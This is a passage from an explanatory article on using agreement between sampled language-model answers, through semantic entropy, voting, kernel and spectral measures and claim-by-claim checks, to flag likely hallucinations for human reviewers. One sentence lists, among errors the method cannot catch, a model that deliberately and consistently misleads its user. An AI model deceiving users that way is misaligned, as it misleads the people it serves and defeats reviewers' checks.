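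Under the first definition, the lower bound is plausible but not very informative, since a measure of variation should be good at finding errors that vary. Testing the bound under the second definition would require labelling each error by its cause, and the researchers labelled answers only as right or wrong. Either way, a review team can't remove the repeated errors from its queue beforehand, so the overall figure of 0.79 is more useful.

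### Language models checking language models

Karin Verspoor, a computer scientist at RMIT University in Australia, wrote a commentary on the study in *Nature*. The study used one language model to answer the questions, a second to group the answers and a third to grade them, which she compared to "fighting fire with fire". Scimex's *Could AI help us detect when AI is lying?*, which carries the publisher's press release, quotes her warning that using a language model to evaluate such a method "does seem circular, and might be biased".

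GPT-3.5 grouped the answers and GPT-4 graded them. Both models come from OpenAI, and the results could be biased if they make the same mistakes. If both tended to treat a more detailed answer as having a different meaning, some right answers would get both a high entropy and a grade of "wrong". This would raise the AUROC even though the method had found no real error.

Several features of the research reduce this concern. None of the six models that wrote the short answers came from OpenAI. GPT-4 graded each answer against a reference answer, so it didn't have to supply the facts itself, and the researchers checked its grades against human ones. In the biography experiment, they labelled the claims true or false by hand, and semantic entropy still had a higher AUROC than the methods they compared it with.

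In their 2023 experiments, Kuhn and colleagues grouped answers with the small DeBERTa model and graded them by word overlap. On TriviaQA, they tried four grading rules of varying strictness. The model's measured accuracy ranged from 39% to 51%, but semantic entropy's AUROC stayed at 0.83 or 0.84 and was higher than naive entropy's each time. On CoQA, its lead almost disappeared under the strictest rule, which required an exact match (0.675 against 0.673). So semantic entropy can outperform naive entropy without a language model as grader, but the size of its lead depends partly on how researchers define a correct answer.

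### Limits that the researchers stated

In Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another's Lies?*, Verspoor said the paper "only covers one little corner of this space". Farquhar and colleagues largely agree. They list four sources of error that semantic entropy won't catch: learned falsehoods, faulty reasoning, training that doesn't suit a new setting, and a model that deliberately and consistently misleads its user. In the Oxford press release, Farquhar called confident, systematic failures the most dangerous kind.

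They also don't distinguish between uncertainty from a gap in the model's knowledge and uncertainty from the question itself. If someone asks for a French city, a model might answer Paris, Lyon and Nice in different samples. Semantic entropy would be high, but a reviewer would find nothing wrong with any of the answers.

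## How do other measures of agreement between samples differ?

Other checks use the same kind of samples as semantic entropy but score them differently. Some measure the size of the largest group of samples that share a meaning, and others replace the groups with degrees of similarity. A check can also compare the samples with the answer the user will see, or vary the wording of the question. These choices affect which answers reach a reviewer.

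### Voting on the final answer

Majority voting began as a way to get better answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models solve each problem many times, writing out their reasoning, and took the most common final answer. They called this self-consistency. In one example, the model had to find the distance between Henry's two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. It answered 40 when it always took its top-scoring token, but two sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25, by different reasoning. The method assumes that correct solutions tend to agree on a final answer more than incorrect ones do.

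Taking a majority vote over 40 samples per problem raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the solution's length-normalised probability made little difference (74.1%), because the model assigned similar probabilities to all its solutions. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compares seven ways to weight votes by confidence, in 280 combinations of method, dataset and model. None had a statistically significant advantage over a plain majority vote.

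Voting lowers accuracy when the most common answer is wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is right 65% of the time. A majority of nine samples is then right 83% of the time. If each sample is right only 35% of the time, the majority is right just 17% of the time, which is worse than a single sample. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) explains that voting removes the randomness of sampling but leaves any systematic bias in place. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and found that voting lowered accuracy on 57% of the problems for Qwen2.5-7B and 66% for Llama-3-8B.

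### The majority's share as a confidence score

A vote also produces a simple confidence score, which is the share of samples that gave the winning answer:

Majority share = (samples that match the most common answer) / (all samples)

*Mirror-Consistency* (2024) describes this as the most common way to get a confidence score from repeated samples. Wang and colleagues found that the share correlated highly with accuracy on GSM8K, and suggested using a low share as a sign that the model doesn't know the answer.

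The share of samples that agree on an answer isn't the probability that the answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a positive correlation between agreement and correctness in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark, but it was never above 0.6. The majority answer was wrong on 48% of the GPQA questions where at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed.

Majority share and entropy can also put questions in a different order:

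| Split of ten samples | Majority share | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 50% | 0.693 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 60% | 1.228 |

Sorting the queue by entropy puts the second question ahead of the first, because its answers are more scattered. Sorting by majority share reverses the order, because no answer to the first question has more than half the samples.

The better order depends on how the service chooses the answer it delivers. Assume for simplicity that each answer's share of the samples is also its chance of being right. If the service delivers the most common answer, it will be wrong 50% of the time on the first question and 40% on the second. A reviewer should then start with the even split, which may also be quicker to resolve because it has only two candidates. If the service delivers one answer drawn at random, it will be wrong 50% of the time on the first question and 60% on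 the second (1 − 0.6 × 0.6 − 4 × 0.1 × 0.1), so the scattered case should come first.

Both orders are available from a single formula, Rényi entropy, which has an adjustable setting q:

H_q = ln(Σ pᵢ^q) / (1 − q)

As q approaches 1, this formula becomes ordinary entropy. As q grows, rare answers count for less, until the score depends only on the share of the most common answer. At q = 2, the scattered question still scores higher, at 0.916 against 0.693. At very large q, its score falls to 0.511 and the order reverses. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) uses this formula so that a team can choose how much weight to give rare meanings.

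### Replacing clusters with degrees of similarity

Majority share and semantic entropy both need a yes-or-no decision on whether two answers match, but some answers partly match. Suppose a model is sampled three times and says that a bridge opened "in 1931", "in the early 1930s" and "in 1957". The first answer entails the second, but not vice versa, so the strict two-way test puts them in separate clusters. The discrete semantic entropy is 1.099, the same as for three incompatible years.

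*Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by giving each pair of answers a degree of similarity. DeBERTa compares each pair in both directions, and each direction adds 1 to the similarity for entailment, 0.5 for a neutral result and 0 for a contradiction. "1931" and "the early 1930s" therefore have a similarity of 1.5, and each has a similarity of 0 with "1957".

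In the best-performing version, the software then treats the links as a network that conducts heat. It calculates how much heat would flow from each answer to the others in a set time, and counts answers that exchange more heat as more similar. With a time setting of 0.73, and after rescaling so that each answer has a similarity of 1 with itself, the result is:

| | 1931 | Early 1930s | 1957 |
|---|---|---|---|
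| **1931** | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| **Early 1930s** | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| **1957** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The software divides every entry by the number of answers, three, and finds the eigenvalues of the matrix. These show how the variety in the answers divides among independent directions. Here they are 0.600, 0.333 and 0.067. The first represents what the two 1930s answers have in common, the second represents 1957, and the third is the small difference between the 1930s answers. The score is the entropy of the eigenvalues λ, known as von Neumann entropy:

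VNE = −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ = 0.306 + 0.366 + 0.181 = 0.853

If the first two answers had nothing in common, the score would be 1.099, and if they were identical, it would be 0.637. Both scores equal the discrete semantic entropy, and Nikitin and colleagues prove that a suitable similarity matrix can reproduce semantic entropy for any set of clusters. Measures called "spectral" also use eigenvalues. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2025) uses one that computes the same entropy but gets its similarities from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a sentence.

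Nguyen and colleagues proposed a simpler measure, semantic nearest neighbour entropy (SNNE), which doesn't need eigenvalues:

SNNE = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln Σⱼ exp[f(aᵢ, aⱼ) / τ]

Here n is the number of answers, f is the similarity between two of them, and τ is a scale factor, usually 1. The inner sum is larger when an answer is more similar to the others. The exponential gives extra weight to the most similar answers, so one outlier has less effect than it would in a plain average. For "1931", the sum is e¹ + e^0.8 + e⁰ = 5.94, and its logarithm is 1.782. "The early 1930s" gets the same value and "1957" gets 1.551. The average is 1.705, so the SNNE is −1.705. In this example, scores closer to zero mean more disagreement.

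EigenScore, from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, compares the model's hidden states instead of the text. For each answer, the software takes the hidden state from a middle layer at the last token. It then builds a matrix of how these states vary together, adds 0.001 to the diagonal, and averages the logarithms of the K eigenvalues:

EigenScore = (1/K) Σ ln λᵢ

The product of the eigenvalues behaves like the volume that the answers span, which is large when they point in different directions. If the answers are nearly the same, the volume shrinks toward zero and the score becomes very negative.

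The next table compares the measures on four sets of answers. Similarity is 1 for identical answers, 0.8 for the partial match and 0 for different years. The same similarity matrix is used in place of one computed from the hidden states.

| Three samples | Discrete semantic entropy | Von Neumann entropy | SNNE | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1931, 1931, 1931 | 0 | 0 | −2.099 | −4.239 |
| 1931, 1931, 1957 | 0.637 | 0.637 | −1.758 | −2.071 |
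| 1931, early 1930s, 1957 | 1.099 | 0.853 | −1.705 | −0.338 |
| 1931, 1944, 1957 | 1.099 | 1.099 | −1.551 | 0.001 |

Only discrete semantic entropy fails to separate the last two rows. The measures use different scales, so a threshold for one doesn't apply to another. McCabe and colleagues point out that Kernel Language Entropy and SNNE, as implemented, don't directly estimate the entropy over meaning clusters.

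EigenScore can also rank questions differently from entropy. If repeated answers have identical hidden states, the score depends mainly on the number of different answers. Ten samples split eight, one and one would score −4.63, and ten split evenly between two answers would score −5.20, so the first set is more uncertain by EigenScore. By entropy, the even split is slightly more uncertain (0.693 against 0.639). The effect is weaker in practice because differently worded answers have different hidden states even if they agree.

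### Do degrees of similarity help?

Nikitin and colleagues tested their method on 60 combinations of model and dataset, and it usually beat semantic entropy. With Llama 2 70B Chat on TriviaQA, for example, its AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy. But when Nguyen and colleagues averaged results over five question-answering datasets, the heat version did no better than discrete semantic entropy on any of six models. The two teams graded answers differently, which may explain part of the difference in results.

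SNNE beat discrete semantic entropy on all six models, by 0.01 to 0.04. Some of that lead may come from the test itself, because Nguyen and colleagues used shared words both to measure similarity between samples and to grade answers against a reference answer. An odd wording could therefore raise the uncertainty score and lower the grade, even if the answer was right.

Answers can also share most of their words and still disagree on the facts. "The bridge opened in 1931" and "The bridge opened in 1932" share four of their five words, which gives a similarity of 0.8, the same as for the partial match above, but at least one of them must be false. Li and Du note that embeddings have a similar problem, because they can rate two statements on the same topic as similar even if the facts conflict. They therefore multiply the embedding similarity by a score for mutual entailment and, in their standard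 setting, take the square root. If the two sentences had an embedding similarity of 0.95 but an entailment score of only 0.04, the combined similarity would be 0.19. A review team that cares about exact doses, dates or amounts needs some safeguard like this, or a graded measure may miss the disagreements that matter most.

EigenScore had an AUROC of 0.80 for LLaMA-7B on CoQA, compared with 0.75 for the average word overlap between samples. On TriviaQA's very short answers, it did slightly worse than a score based only on one answer's token probabilities. EigenScore also needs access to the model's hidden states, which commercial services generally don't provide.

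### Agreement with the answer being delivered

All the scores so far describe the whole set of samples. A reviewer, however, has to judge one particular answer. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, distinguish between uncertainty about a question and confidence in a specific answer. They calculate both from the same similarities. With m samples, the confidence in answer sⱼ is its average similarity to all of them, including itself:

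C(sⱼ) = (1/m) Σᵢ similarity(sᵢ, sⱼ)

The uncertainty of the question is 1 minus the average of these confidence values.

Suppose nine of ten samples say that the bridge opened in 1931 and one says 1957. If different years have a similarity of 0, the confidence is 0.9 for each 1931 answer and 0.1 for the 1957 answer. The uncertainty is only 0.18 and the semantic entropy is 0.325, so the question would probably pass a check on either score. But if the service shows each user a randomly drawn answer, one user in ten will see "1957". A check on the confidence of the delivered answer flags that user's answer, which a check on the samples alone doesn't distinguish from the others.

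The gap is even wider if the service produced the delivered answer in another way, such as with a different prompt. All ten samples could give 1931 while the user sees 1957. The entropy would be zero even though no sample matches the delivered answer.

The two scores can also diverge in the opposite direction. In the 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 split, entropy is high, but 60% of the samples support the delivered answer if it is the most common one.

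Lin and colleagues tested both types of score on answers from four models to questions from three datasets. Confidence scores were generally better at predicting whether an individual answer was right, but uncertainty scores still helped identify difficult questions. In one test on TriviaQA, keeping only the best-scoring half of the answers raised LLaMA's accuracy from 62% to around 90%.

Some checks combine agreement with token probabilities. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested one called CoCoA in *From Tokens to Semantics*. CoCoA multiplies the model's uncertainty about the delivered answer's tokens by that answer's average dissimilarity to the samples. The score is high when the tokens had low probabilities and few samples support the answer. If every sample matches the answer, the dissimilarity is close to zero, so the score is too, even if the token probabilities are low.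 SelfCheckGPT similarly compares a delivered answer with other samples, but for longer text.

### Rewording the question

Resampling changes the random draws but leaves the question the same. If the wording pushes the model toward one answer, it does so in every sample. For example, Wang and colleagues used the question "Is Albany, Georgia the most populous US Albany?", to which the answer is no. Because the question names the wrong city, a model might accept it and answer yes in all of ten samples. Asking "Which US city called Albany has the most people?" removes that suggestion. If the model answers yes to the first version and names Albany, New York, in reply to the second, the conflict is a reason to review the answer.

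Walha and colleagues studied a related method in which the new versions spell out different things the user might have meant. They took it from work by Hou and colleagues in 2024. Their example is "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?", which could refer to a team or a player. One language model writes up to ten clarified versions, and the model under test answers each of them ten times. The software then splits the total entropy into two parts:

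Total = average entropy within each version + variation between versions

If every answer to the team version is "the New York Yankees" and every answer to the player version is "Yogi Berra", the total entropy is 0.693, assuming the two names have a similarity of 0. The entropy within each version is zero, so all the variation comes from the question's ambiguity. The service could ask the user which version they meant, and a reviewer wouldn't need to check any facts. If the answers instead split evenly between the same two names under both versions, all 0.693 would come from variation within the versions, which suggests a gap in the model's knowledge.

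This interpretation depends on the versions having different meanings. Suppose two versions are true paraphrases, and the model always answers 1931 to one and 1932 to the other. The formula gives the same result as for the World Series question, but here the question isn't ambiguous. The model is sensitive to the wording, and at least one answer is wrong. A team that uses rewording to find errors should therefore look at the total as well as the split.

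In tests on TriviaQA, Walha and colleagues found that clarifications helped more than graded similarity. The table shows the AUROC for detecting wrong answers from Microsoft's Phi-4 and Meta's LLaMA 4 Maverick.

| Method | Clarified versions? | Graded similarity? | Phi-4 | LLaMA 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | No | No | 0.847 | 0.716 |
| Kernel Language Entropy | No | Yes | 0.862 | 0.720 |
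| Hou and colleagues' method | Yes | No | 0.895 | 0.828 |
| Walha and colleagues' method | Yes | Yes | 0.919 | 0.848 |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the methods with clarifications could use up to 100 answers per question and the others used ten. The pattern was also less clear on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, where Kernel Language Entropy without clarifications had the highest AUROC for Phi-4.

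Changing the prompt doesn't always add as much variety as sampling does. Wang and colleagues rearranged the worked examples in the prompt 40 times, took the model's top-choice answer each time, and chose the final answer by vote. For Google's LaMDA-137B on GSM8K, this raised accuracy from 17.1% to 19.2%, while voting over 40 samples from a single prompt raised it to 27.7%. The experiment didn't change the wording of the question, and it measured the accuracy of the vote, so it doesn't show which method is better at finding errors. But it is a reason to draw several samples for each wording.

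## How can a long answer be checked claim by claim?

Software can check a long answer by splitting it into claims, turning each claim into questions, and measuring how much the model's answers to those questions vary. Farquhar and colleagues tested this method on biographies written by GPT-4, and it detected false claims more reliably than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true. Later research suggests that very small claims are hard to turn into good questions, and that a false claim that follows from an earlier false claim may get a low variation score.

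### Why resampling a paragraph fails

Semantic entropy works for short answers because every sample answers the same question. When a model writes a biography, it also chooses which facts to mention and in what order. Suppose it knows ten facts about a person and puts five in each biography. If it were equally likely to choose any of the 252 possible sets of five, there would be an 83% chance that ten sampled biographies all had different sets. No biography would then entail any other, and semantic entropy would reach its maximum of 2.303 even if every fact was right.

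Resampling one sentence at a time has the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues note that when a model regenerates a sentence from the preceding text, the new version often covers a different subject, such as the person's family in one sample and their profession in the next. These differences reflect uncertainty about which subject comes next, and they can occur even when the model would get every fact right.

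### Checking sentences against other samples

SelfCheckGPT, an earlier method, avoids this by looking for each statement anywhere in the other samples. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) had a model write one passage and then sampled 20 more from the same prompt. They scored each sentence in the first passage by how far the 20 samples supported or contradicted it. A fact the model has learned should appear in many of the samples, whatever the order. If the model made the fact up, the samples should give other versions of it or leave it out.

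They tried five ways to compare a sentence with the samples. The simplest counts how often each word appears in the samples and treats a sentence with rare words as suspect. The second, BERTScore, uses embeddings to find the most similar sentence in each sample. The third generates multiple-choice questions about the sentence and checks whether the different passages lead to the same answers. In the fourth, DeBERTa estimates the probability that a sample contradicts the sentence. In the fifth, a general-purpose language model judges whether each sample supports the sentence. A "yes" counts as 0, a "no" as 1 and an unclear reply as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average. With 12 yeses, 6 noes and 2 unclear replies, the score would be 0.35.

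The test set had 1,908 sentences from 238 Wikipedia-style passages about people, all written by GPT-3. Human annotators found at least a minor error in 73% of the sentences. Manakul and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged sentences that contain an error, averaged over all thresholds. Random flagging would score 73.0. The variant that asked a language model scored 93.4, and the DeBERTa variant scored 92.5. The best score from GPT-3's token probabilities was 87.5.

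One limitation is that a sentence can mix true and false facts. "She was born in Bristol in 1931" could have the right city but the wrong year, and the sentence would still get only one score.

### Turning claims into questions

The procedure in the *Nature* paper scores individual claims and samples answers to specific questions instead of whole passages. GPT-4 first lists the factual claims in the paragraph, each as a separate sentence. Farquhar and colleagues agreed with its lists for every biography they tested.

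A language model then writes six questions that the claim could answer. It is told to avoid yes-or-no questions and to leave out the claim's specific facts, which could give away the answer. For the claim "She was born in Bristol", it should ask "Where was she born?" rather than "Was she born in Bristol?", which makes a yes more likely. The model writes the questions in two batches of three because a single batch sometimes missed obvious parts of the claim. Even so, the researchers found that poorly aimed questions were the main source of errors.

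Next, GPT-4 answers each question three times, in as few words as possible. Without that instruction, it tended to give long answers full of hedges. The prompt also contains the user's original request and the text that came before the claim. This lets GPT-4 work out whom a pronoun like "she" refers to, but it also puts any earlier mistake in the prompt.

The software adds the original claim to the three answers, groups the four by meaning, and computes the discrete semantic entropy. Without the claim, three answers of "Bath" would score zero even though they contradict "She was born in Bristol". With it, they score 0.562. Four items can split in only five ways:

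| How the four items split | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0 |
| 3, 1 | 0.562 |
| 2, 2 | 0.693 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 1.040 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.386 |

The claim's score is the average over its six questions.

The looser matching rule is important here because the claim is a full sentence and the answers are only a few words long. "She was born in Bristol in 1931" entails "Bristol", but "Bristol" doesn't entail the year. Strict two-way entailment would put the claim in its own cluster, and the question would score 0.562 even if all three answers were right. The looser rule requires entailment in only one direction, so correct answers can join the claim's cluster.

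Refusals need a separate rule because GPT-4 often declined to answer, unlike the models in the short-answer tests, which rarely did. Three refusals agree with each other, so together with the claim they would score only 0.562, even though they suggest that the model doesn't know the fact. The software gives a question the maximum entropy if more than half of the answers contain "not available", "not provided", "unknown" or "unclear". The rule only matches words, so it would also penalize a correct answer such as "The painter is unknown".

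### A worked example

Suppose a model writes three sentences about Edith Marlow, an invented botanist: "Edith Marlow was born in Bristol. She trained as an architect. She designed public buildings." The first claim is true and the other two are false.

For the first claim, five of the six questions get the answer "Bristol" every time. The sixth, "What do we know about her early life?", is too vague. The model answers "born in Bristol", "her father kept a shop" and "she left school at 14". Only the first matches the claim, so counting the claim itself, the split is 2, 1, 1 and the entropy is 1.040. The other five questions have zero entropy, so the claim's score, the average over all six, is 0.173.

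For the second claim, the answers to "What did she train as?" are "architect", "painter" and "botanist", again split 2, 1, 1. The other five questions also get conflicting answers.

When the software reaches the third claim, the prompt includes the sentence about training as an architect. The model answers the question "What did she design?" with "buildings" once and "public buildings" twice, and all three answers match the claim.

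| Claim | True? | Splits over the six questions | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Bristol | Yes | Five of 4; one of 2, 1, 1 | 0.173 |
| Trained as an architect | No | Three of 2, 1, 1; two of 2, 2; one of 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.982 |
| Designed public buildings | No | Four of 4; two of 3, 1 | 0.187 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the software flags only the second claim. The third is false but scores almost the same as the true one, because "buildings" is the obvious answer for anyone who has just read that Marlow was an architect.

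### Results for 21 biographies

Farquhar and colleagues tested the procedure on a dataset they called FactualBio. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little detailed coverage elsewhere. The researchers checked the 150 claims in the biographies by hand and found that 45 were false.

The researchers compared semantic entropy with two ways of asking GPT-4 directly. In a version of P(True), they gave GPT-4 a question, the newly sampled answers and the original claim, and asked whether the claim was true. They asked ten times and used the share of yes answers as the score instead of a token probability. In the simpler "self-check", they gave GPT-4 the claim and the text before it, and asked whether the claim was likely to be true. The self-check should work very well if a model can accurately judge which of its own claims are true.

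Semantic entropy had a substantially higher AUROC and AURAC than both. It also gave the best accuracy on the remaining claims when the researchers set aside up to 20% of them (30 claims), starting with the most suspect. Beyond that point, P(True) was slightly more accurate. Semantic entropy was therefore the better choice for a team that could check only a few claims. But the set contained 45 false claims, so a team that checked 30 would miss at least 15 with any method.

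The dataset is too small to measure the difference precisely. For example, with 45 false claims and 105 true ones, an AUROC of 0.80 would have a standard error of about 0.04. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because claims in the same biography aren't independent. The test also covered only one model and one type of text.

### Are questions the best way to test a claim?

A simpler method worked better in a larger comparison. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, tested five models from Google, OpenAI and Meta, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The models wrote biographies and short texts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains.

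The simpler method resembles SelfCheckGPT but scores claims instead of sentences. The software samples ten more full responses, and DeBERTa estimates the probability that each one entails the claim. The average is the claim's support score:

Support = (1/m) Σ P(response j entails the claim)

The table gives the range of AUROCs across the five models, using the best version of each approach.

| Approach | Biographies | Science and geography |
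|---|---|---|
| Compare the claim with whole responses | 0.724–0.794 | 0.669–0.718 |
| Ask questions about the claim | 0.618–0.654 | 0.555–0.590 |

Bouchard and colleagues explain that very small claims lead to poor questions. One of their examples is "Katherine Ryan was an actor." The question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several correct answers, since she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer. The model's answers can vary without any being wrong. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" avoids this problem but reveals the answer. A claim listing all five professions would work better, because the question could ask for the whole list.

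Bouchard and colleagues didn't test the *Nature* procedure directly. They extracted about 25 claims from each response, while FactualBio has about seven larger claims per biography, and they asked one question per claim instead of six. Still, their result weakens the case for the question step, which in the *Nature* version needs 18 extra answers for every claim.

The simpler method may succeed partly because it counts omissions against a claim. A response that doesn't mention a claim doesn't entail it, so the omission lowers the claim's support score. Bouchard and colleagues also tried two scores that don't penalize omissions, and both did worse in all ten combinations of model and dataset. But penalizing omissions can make a true but minor detail look suspect because most responses leave it out.

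The support score can save reviewers a lot of work, but it misses some errors. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biography claims, accuracy rose from 72% to about 90% among the remaining claims.

### False claims that build on earlier ones

The third claim about Edith Marlow shows how an early mistake can make later ones look consistent. Fan, Duan and Xu (2026), in *IUQ*, describe a real case in which a model got a historical figure's profession wrong and invented a life story to match. Other sampled biographies were very similar, so comparing them revealed little disagreement. But when the researchers asked about the profession alone, in a separate session, the model gave inconsistent answers.

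*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured semantic entropy for runs of consecutive unsupported claims in four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Anthropic's Claude searched the web to judge whether evidence supported each claim. Chakrabarti then compared the first unsupported claim in a response with the unsupported claims immediately after it.

| Model | Entropy, first error | Entropy, later errors | First errors | Later errors |
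|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | 763 | 4,588 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | 737 | 2,754 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | 708 | 2,110 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | 650 | 1,448 |

Entropy was 28–34% lower for the later errors, and there were nearly four times as many of them.

According to Chakrabarti, a model is most uncertain when it starts to invent something, because many tokens are plausible at that point. Once the model has drawn one, the rest of the text only has to fit with it. For Qwen3-8B, average next-token entropy rose from 0.57 to 1.39 at the start of the first unsupported claim. It then fell back to 0.63, with half of the rise disappearing in less than one token.

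The model's disagreement with a larger model lasted longer. Chakrabarti defines this disagreement for each possible next token x as:

δ(x) = ln p(x) − ln q(x)

Here p is the probability from the model under test and q is the probability from the larger model. The average of δ² then splits into two parts:

E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var[δ]

The variance, which Chakrabarti calls "risk", is large when the gap between the two models differs widely from token to token. The square root of the variance took 3.4 to 4.6 tokens to fall halfway to its later level.

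Suppose that after "She designed", a model gives "buildings" a probability of 90% and "gardens" 10%. If the larger model gives the same probabilities, δ is zero for both words. If the larger model gives 30% and 70%, δ is 1.10 for "buildings" and −1.95 for "gardens", with a variance of 0.83. The first model's entropy is 0.325 in both cases, so sampling from that model alone can't reveal the disagreement.

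There is also evidence that one error leads to another. In responses that contained both supported and unsupported claims, Qwen3-8B's next claim was unsupported 50% of the time after an unsupported claim and 29% of the time after a supported one. Some of that gap could arise because models are less accurate on some parts of a topic than others. Chakrabarti therefore ran an experiment, using the larger model to reduce the variance of δ while keeping its mean fixed. The rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the response fell by 35–74% across six models from three families. Chakrabarti picked the best setting for each model after seeing the results, so these figures probably overstate the typical effect.

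The finding about semantic entropy is harder to interpret, because Chakrabarti adapted the method. The software compared each claim with 25 full responses to the original prompt, rather than asking questions about the claim. DeBERTa classified each response as entailing the claim, contradicting it or doing neither, and the score was the entropy over these three groups. The score is zero if all 25 responses entail the claim, but also if all 25 contradict it or none mentions it.

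This could account for some of the drop. If one response invents a career for someone, the other 24 may never mention its details. The adapted score would count their shared omission as agreement, whereas the support score from Bouchard and colleagues would rate the same claim as highly suspect. The 25 responses were also written from scratch, without the first error in the prompt, so the test doesn't directly measure the effect of building on that error. The *Nature* procedure puts the earlier text in the prompt, so it could be more vulnerable to this effect, but Chakrabarti didn't test it. The comparison also leaves out true claims, so it doesn't show whether the later errors scored low enough to pass as true.

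One possible remedy is to ask about each claim without the surrounding text, as Fan and colleagues do. Their method combines the answers with a support score from five sampled responses, and it lowers a claim's score if the model contradicted the claims just before it. Across six models, the support score alone had an average AUROC of 0.833 for biographies and 0.723 for other topics, and the full method raised these to 0.864 and 0.740. The gains are modest, and the method can't help if the model gives the same wrong answer in isolation.

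Reviewers who read only the flagged sentences may miss later errors that follow from an earlier one. In the Marlow example, a reviewer would correct "architect" to "botanist" but leave the claim about designing public buildings. Once a reviewer confirms an error, it makes sense to read the claims that follow it, whatever their scores. Chakrabarti's data for Qwen3-8B had more than two of these later errors for every first one. Alternatively, the service could have the model rewrite the rest of the passage from the corrected sentence and then run the check again.

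## When does the check misjudge whether answers agree?

When the software groups answers, it can separate ones that agree, which raises a false alarm, or merge ones that differ, which may hide an error. Even correct groups can mislead when a question has several right answers or more than one reading. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, semantic entropy was much less useful on such questions.

### Splitting answers that agree

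In their *Nature* experiments, Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 70B when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Of the three samples they list, two gave 1 October 1998 and one gave only the year, 1998. These answers are compatible, and the reference answer was 1998. But entailment holds only from the full date to the year, so the answers failed the two-way test and went into separate clusters.

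The three samples fall into two clusters, with shares of two-thirds and one-third, which gives a discrete semantic entropy of 0.637. Merging the clusters would reduce it to zero. Semantic entropy wrongly predicted an arbitrary error here, while naive entropy, which ignores meaning, did not.

The looser matching rule from the biography experiment would fix this case, since it requires entailment in only one direction. But it can also group answers that contradict each other. For example, if the samples are "1998", "1 October 1998" and "1 November 1998", in that order, both full dates join the cluster for "1998" because they entail it. If "1 October 1998" had come first, the November date would have started a new cluster.

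Whether a difference in detail matters depends on the user. Someone writing a short company history may need only the year, but a lawyer checking a deadline needs the day. A service can avoid some of these splits by asking the model for a fixed level of detail, such as the year alone.

Even a low rate of false splits adds up over many comparisons. Suppose all ten samples agree, but the judge wrongly separates 5% of matching pairs. The software compares the other nine samples with the first. If the mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one false split would be 37%. If the threshold is set high enough that one stray answer doesn't trigger a review, a single answer that really disagrees won't trigger one either.

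Refusals are a common source of wrongly split clusters. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes an audit of DeBERTa's clusters for 100 questions from Natural Questions, with ten answers to each. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 checked the clusters and people reviewed its verdicts. The audit found a clustering accuracy of 94%. In most of the mistakes, DeBERTa had separated refusals that were only worded differently, such as long variants of "I am not sure".

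*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites what appears to be the same audit as evidence that general language models judge meaning reliably. But DeBERTa made the clusters in that audit, and a general model only helped to check them.

### Merging answers that differ

In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues describe a case where the software wrongly treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about what encephalitis inflames. The central nervous system also includes the spinal cord, so the difference matters here, even if the two terms are close enough in other contexts.

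The number of samples that gave each answer isn't reported. If six of ten samples were "brain" and four were "central nervous system", the correct entropy would be 0.673. Merging the two answers would reduce it to zero, and the question would pass without review.

Wrong merges are harder to notice than wrong splits. A reviewer who opens the BSkyB question can see at once that the dates are compatible, but nobody opens the encephalitis question, because the software never flags it. A team that audits only flagged questions will therefore underestimate how often its software merges different answers.

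In *Anchor and Check* (2026), researchers replaced exact text matching with a small entailment model for short answers to TriviaQA and NQ-Open questions. They audited 200 pairs of answers that the model had merged and found that 8% of the merges were clearly wrong. The change also lowered the AUROC of every agreement-based method they tested, by 0.011 to 0.026. They caution that this result may not hold for other entailment models.

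Grouping by meaning clearly helped in the *Nature* study, where the answers were full sentences. Answers of one or two words are less often worded differently when they mean the same thing, so an entailment model has fewer of them to match, and it can still wrongly group answers with different meanings.

### Which judge makes fewer mistakes?

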